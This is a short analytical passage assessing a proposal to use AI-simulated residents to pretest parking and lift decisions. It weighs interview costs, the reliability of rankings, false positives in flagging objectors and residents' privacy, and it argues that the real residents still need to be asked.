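Chen and colleagues' plan to test policies on simulated residents is attractive mainly because it is cheap. A committee could compare dozens of parking schemes this way, drop the ones that seem likely to cause trouble, and take three or four to a residents' meeting. If the residents still make the decision, a wrong prediction at this stage does limited harm.

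The low price doesn't include the two-hour interview with each resident. In the American study, Park and colleagues paid participants $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. They suggest collecting this much detail only when researchers expect to use the simulations for many purposes. A committee that wants opinions on one lift could ask everyone in the building in less time than one interview takes. Simulation makes more sense if the committee can use the same interviews for years of decisions, although residents' views and circumstances will change in that time.

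It's also unknown whether the simulations would rank the parking schemes correctly. The Baltimore results give some reason for hope, because rankings were much more accurate than percentages. But the largest errors in that study were on questions about people's own neighbourhoods, such as how many neighbours they know by name. Chen and colleagues could test this by registering a simulated ranking of several schemes before residents vote on them.

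Using the simulations to predict what a particular resident will say is much riskier. Chen and colleagues write that parking and lift decisions "hinge on residents' subjective preferences, not on their reported circumstances". Statistical correction can't help, because it adjusts a total without making any single prediction more accurate.

Even a far better model would have difficulty identifying the few people who object. Suppose five of 100 households would refuse to pay for a lift, and a model correctly identifies 80% of the objectors and 90% of the rest. It would flag four of the objectors and miss one, who could still block the lift. It would also flag nine or ten households that would have agreed to pay, so about seven in ten of the flagged households would be false positives.

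Both kinds of error could hurt people. A committee might pressure a household that never objected, or plan as if someone had agreed when they hadn't. Residents interviewed about their lives may also not expect officials to use those interviews to guess how they will vote.

A committee can avoid much of this risk by asking the simulation what residents might object to, instead of who would object. If several simulated residents complain that the lift would block light to the ground floor, the committee can check the drawings and raise the issue with everyone who lives there. The objection is worth checking even if the simulation attributed it to the wrong person.

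Better models would not remove the need to ask real people. The Pew Research Center accepts that AI may eventually imitate people's answers more accurately, but it considers asking people for their views a core principle of polling. The case for asking is stronger with a lift, because the committee needs each household's agreement to pay, while a poll only reports opinions.
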